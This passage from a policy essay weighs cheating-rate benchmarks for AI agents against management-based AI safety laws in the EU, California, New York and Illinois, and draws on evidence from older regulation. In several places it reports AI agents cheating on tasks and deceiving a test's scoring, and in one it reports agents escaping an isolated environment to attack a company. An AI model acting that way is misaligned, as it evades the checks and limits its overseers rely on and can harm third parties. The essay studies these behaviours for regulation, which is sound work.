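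The rate does not measure how much harm the cheating does, so an agent that skips a dull check counts the same as one that destroys a customer's records. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant. The number of tasks also matters, since at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a model that carried out a million similar tasks a day would cheat in 8,000 of them.

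Two agents with the same average rate of cheating can also behave differently. One might cheat every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, while another cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario, and both would score 4 per cent. A customer could avoid the fault only in the first agent, by not giving it that kind of work. A low rate of cheating is also no evidence that an agent is safe in other ways. Google's newest models do worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting hidden instructions that attackers place in material an agent reads.

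The most important question is whether cheating in 25 scenarios predicts behaviour elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it does. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring system. These cases make the link plausible, but they don't show how much more harm to expect from a model that cheats in 8 per cent of runs than from one that cheats in 4 per cent.

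User reports cannot yet provide a rate of incidents per task. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents and classes 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the site does not record how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. A regulator could require developers to report incidents and the number of tasks, then check whether models that misbehaved more often in tests also caused more incidents per task.

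A regulator could set a threshold now, but it would have to decide how to treat uncertainty and how many scenarios to test. If the limit were a cheating rate of 5 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 per cent with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, would pass on its average but fail if the regulator wanted confidence that the true rate was below the limit. Repeating the same scenarios would reduce only part of this uncertainty. Even a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios might still cheat in up to about 11 per cent of scenarios of that kind. The regulator would need about 60 scenarios without any cheating to bring this upper bound below 5 per cent.

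The rule would also have to specify the instructions the agent receives. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although such instructions increased cheating in four models. A developer could add a warning for the test and leave it out of the product. The regulator should therefore test the agent with the instructions and tools that customers will get.

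With these precautions, a cheating rate could work as a trigger for further investigation, as the four-fifths rule does in employment. If a model cheats in half of its runs on ordinary tasks, a regulator has good reason to demand an explanation before a company lets it manage payments or medical records. Passing the test would show only that the model rarely cheated on those tasks. A standard for a narrower product, such as an agent that maintains software, would be stronger, because the regulator could base the scenarios on the work the agent will do and compare the results with later incidents.

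## Whether management rules avoid the measurement problem

Benchmarks cannot yet predict how a general-purpose model will behave across all its uses, so a government may prefer to regulate how the developer looks for risks and controls them. Coglianese recommended this in 2023, and the main laws on AI safety now work this way, letting developers choose their own tests and safeguards. But somebody still has to decide, for each system, whether a risk is low enough.

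### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act applies management rules to high-risk systems, including those that sort job applications. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the current text, requires providers to identify foreseeable risks and take measures against them, so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the article does not specify who should define them.

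European standards bodies are writing a standard to help companies comply. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and explains how to choose and document them, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The legislature also left those levels open, so the decision falls to the provider. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly so that companies would have such standards first. The draft could still change, since public comment in Germany closed only on 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

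The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company must explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable, add a safety margin for errors in its tests, and release the model only if it judges every risk acceptable. It may express each risk estimate as a probability or in words such as "moderate".

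CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept under the code but must choose in advance. This is meant to stop them from relaxing their criteria when a release is due. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The protection is limited because the code does not forbid companies outright from loosening their criteria later. A company may update its framework if it records how and why, and it must give each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office could object that the new criteria were no longer state of the art.

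Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share the same core template. The three laws cover frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control.

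Legislators therefore quantified the severity of a catastrophe but not its probability. A developer that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident each year and one that accepts only 1 in a million could both comply if they published their approach and followed it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a framework describing the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. It does not set those thresholds or forbid the release of a model that crosses one.

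New York came closer to requiring an outcome. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to interpret this loosely specified performance standard. The amended Act follows California's template instead.

Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026) note that neither California nor New York requires one.

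| Rule | Outcome it names | Who sets the threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Acceptable remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights | The provider, under the draft standard | Assessment before sale, which many providers carry out themselves |
| EU code of practice | Acceptable systemic risk | The company, with written reasons | Reports to the AI Office and access for outside evaluators |
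| California SB 53 | Control of catastrophic risk | The developer | Summaries to a state agency |
| New York RAISE Act | Control of catastrophic risk | The developer | Reports to the state, but no compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Control of catastrophic risk | The developer | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 |

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which had not passed as of early December 2026, would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. Transformer reports that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to decide which models were dangerous without a threshold set in law.

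### Why an audit still needs a measure

A firm that must reduce risk to an acceptable level has to know what that level is and whether it has reached it. An auditor needs to know the same things to confirm that the firm succeeded and didn't just fill in the forms. A management rule therefore depends on everything that a performance standard requires, but leaves the firm to supply it.

The hiring model in the earlier engineering example selected 80 per cent of qualified men and 80 per cent of qualified women, but its impact ratio was 0.4. A provider that measured discrimination by true positive rates could find the risk acceptable and sell the model, while a provider that required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 would have to reject it. Both could have competent staff and complete records. An applicant's chances would depend on which definition the employer's provider preferred, and no elected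 body would have chosen between the definitions.

The Illinois law requires an auditor to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Because the developer must follow its own framework, the auditor can identify where it failed to do so. But the law does not require the auditor to say whether the framework was strict enough.

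Holding developers to their own promises may reward vagueness. One developer might promise not to release a model if, in a controlled trial, it raises novices' success at a hazardous laboratory task by more than ten percentage points. Another might promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" after "careful review". If the first released a model that raised success by 12 points, the auditor would report a deviation. It is hard to think of a trial result that would put the second in breach. A developer worried about penalties, which Latham & Watkins put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, would have reason to make the vaguer promise. The EU code reduces this problem by requiring tiers to be measurable.

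Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In finance, these standards tell an accountant how to gather evidence, while separate accounting rules determine what counts as revenue or debt. AI safety has no agreed equivalent of those accounting rules. The law firm Cooley (2026), which advises technology companies, expects AI audits to involve complex judgments about whether models are safe and whether safeguards work. If so, auditors will have to use their own criteria, and a developer could look for an auditor whose criteria suited it. The law forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses whom to hire.

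In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion about audits in general. They argued that uniform criteria an auditor could apply in practice are difficult to identify because experts disagree on how to measure values such as fairness. They also doubted that any US agency had the resources to carry out AI audits itself, and warned that it is notoriously difficult to ensure that private auditors are independent and accurate. Their analysis predates the Illinois law, which tries to make auditors independent by banning financial ties between developer and auditor but does not supply uniform criteria for the audits.

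Carmakers make the same complaint about the UN's rules for driverless vehicles, which rely heavily on audited safety management. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told the US road safety regulator that regulating a firm's processes "does not establish a safety performance floor". It argued that the result depends on the judgment of the people involved, and that third-party review does not remove that subjectivity. The point about the floor is correct, although the Alliance's members would also have less paperwork if the regulator agreed. Two manufacturers could follow the same procedure carefully and still build cars that differ greatly in safety, unless another part of the rules set a minimum.

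### When a company changes its own limits

A company can also change a threshold it sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary policy of pausing training or release if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

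The change affected what the company would do when its safeguards were inadequate for a danger, more than the level at which it would recognise the danger. For a regulator, this is similar to changing the level, since a limit does little if nothing has to happen when a model exceeds it. A company could defend such a change on the grounds that if it paused alone, less careful competitors might overtake it. But the acceptable risk then depends on what competitors are doing, whereas a legal limit could bind all of them at once.

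California's SB 53 does not prevent such changes, but a developer that materially modifies the framework it publishes under the law must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It need not show that the new version is as safe as the old one, so it can raise its threshold if it does so openly. A voluntary policy that is separate from the legal framework may not be covered. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

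A regulator that sets a threshold can also relax it, as the retreat from the four-fifths rule shows. But a US agency that changes a binding rule usually has to propose the change, take comments and defend its reasons in court.

### What firms know that regulators don't

Defenders of management rules can accept much of this and still think such rules are the best option available. A developer knows its product better than a regulator does, so it can measure orders for a restaurant and missed tumours for a hospital. A regulator that had to write one standard for both would probably choose something useless. Procedural duties are also easier to agree on than thresholds. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, margins that a bill setting a number for acceptable catastrophic risk would have been very unlikely to get.

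A firm may also find cheap improvements because the law requires it to look for problems. If a developer discovers during a required review that its agents can delete customers' backups, the developer can remove that permission without anyone deciding how many lost backups are acceptable. The objection about thresholds matters much more when a safeguard is expensive or the only remedy is to delay a release.

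Management rules could help regulators develop common measures, because they oblige firms to keep records and report incidents. If most companies that signed the EU code tested their models for help with biological weapons in much the same way, the AI Office could make that test standard and start comparing results. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, so the comparison would be manageable. They also wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, because people who can judge such reports are scarce. Outside researchers will find it harder to help because, as CSET notes, companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions.

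Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make comparison easier. From January 2029, a state agency must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with any recommended changes to the law and anonymised information about incidents.

But the incident reports may contain little to learn from. Under the Illinois definition, losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without injuring anyone, so a similar event might never be reported to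 the agency. Road safety researchers learned about driverless cars from thousands of minor crashes, together with the number of miles driven. A regulator that collects reports of only the most serious incidents, without recording how much people used the models, could not calculate how often even those incidents occur for a given amount of use.

### Pollution plans, juice and paperwork

There is better evidence on older management rules than on those for AI. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied laws in 14 American states that generally required factories to analyse their processes and write a plan for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals, but not to reach a set level of pollution. She used the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register to which factories report their releases, to compare changes at just over 31,000 plants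 in states with and without planning laws.

The comparison matters because releases were also falling in states without such a law. If they fell from 100 units to 80 in those states and from 100 to 56 in states with the law, its estimated effect would be 30 per cent, because 56 is 30 per cent below 80, rather than the full 44 per cent. Bennear's actual estimate was also about 30 per cent. The effect faded after roughly six years, perhaps because factories made the easy improvements first, or because planning had become routine.

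This supports management rules, since pollution fell even though the government had not set a threshold. But states that adopted planning laws may have differed from the others in ways the statistics did not capture. Factories also reported their own figures, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear found that plants dropping below this reporting limit might account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in releases there.

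Bennear could detect an effect only because every large factory in the country already reported its releases in pounds. Researchers needed this common measure to find out whether the planning laws had worked, even though the laws could work without one. No comparable register exists for the harm that AI models do.

Food safety provides a second test. After contaminated apple juice killed a child in 1996, the FDA required juice makers to plan for contamination much as meat processors do. It issued the rule in 2001 and phased it in. In *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, the economists Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) used national records of food-poisoning outbreaks to compare illness before and after the rule. They estimated that juice caused several hundred fewer illnesses a year after the rule.

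The result is encouraging, though other changes may have contributed. Some companies had begun pasteurising their juice after the 1996 outbreak, and from 1998 untreated juice had to carry a warning label. Besides imposing management duties, the rule set a tightly specified performance standard, requiring processors to cut the most dangerous microbe in their juice by a factor of 100,000. The study therefore supports combining planning with a measured outcome, but it cannot show what planning alone would have achieved. Nobody can yet write an equivalent requirement for a language model, because nobody knows how to count what the developer should reduce.

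Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair's *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) examined safety management in Australian mining and found that well-designed systems from head office could have little influence at mines where workers distrusted management. Staff there might complete the required procedures as a ritual while working much as before. An auditor who read only the documents could easily mistake such a mine for a safe one.

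Regulators can make this mistake too. After the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, members of Congress examined BP's plan for dealing with spills there. It discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed as a contact a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. Other oil companies' plans had similar errors. The government had approved these plans, although anyone with basic knowledge of the region could have seen that nobody had thought carefully about them.

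Such cases do not show how often planning becomes mere paperwork, but they suggest that an AI auditor should test a developer's safeguards, because reading the developer's framework will not reveal whether the safeguards work. The auditor could pick a safeguard the framework describes, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and hire people to try to get past it. Part of the audit would then be a performance test, and the auditor would need to decide beforehand how many successful attacks were too many.

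### AI laws already in force

Researchers have had little time to study the effects of the newest laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Most of Illinois's law takes effect that same month, and its audits begin a year later. The EU's postponed rules on high-risk systems will not apply for about another year. No study appears to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced harm.

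Researchers could at least check whether companies now have thresholds. In July 2025 CSET, drawing on assessments of the leading developers, described acceptable risk levels as "almost universally undefined". Researchers could repeat those assessments, count how many developers have since set measurable limits, and record each time a developer tightened or loosened one. California's requirement that developers publish justifications should make this easier. A rise in the number of thresholds would show that the laws had changed companies' documents, but Gunningham and Sinclair's study of mines is a reason not to assume that behaviour had changed too.

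A study of harm like Bennear's would be much harder for frontier models. Bennear compared thousands of factories under planning laws with thousands of others, but only a few companies build frontier models, and most of them sell everywhere. Researchers could compare companies that signed the EU code with those that did not, using a common measure such as the rate at which their agents cheat. But companies chose whether to sign. CSET reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the code, while Meta had said it would not sign. If the signatories' models behaved better, the code might be the reason, or more careful companies might have been more willing to sign.
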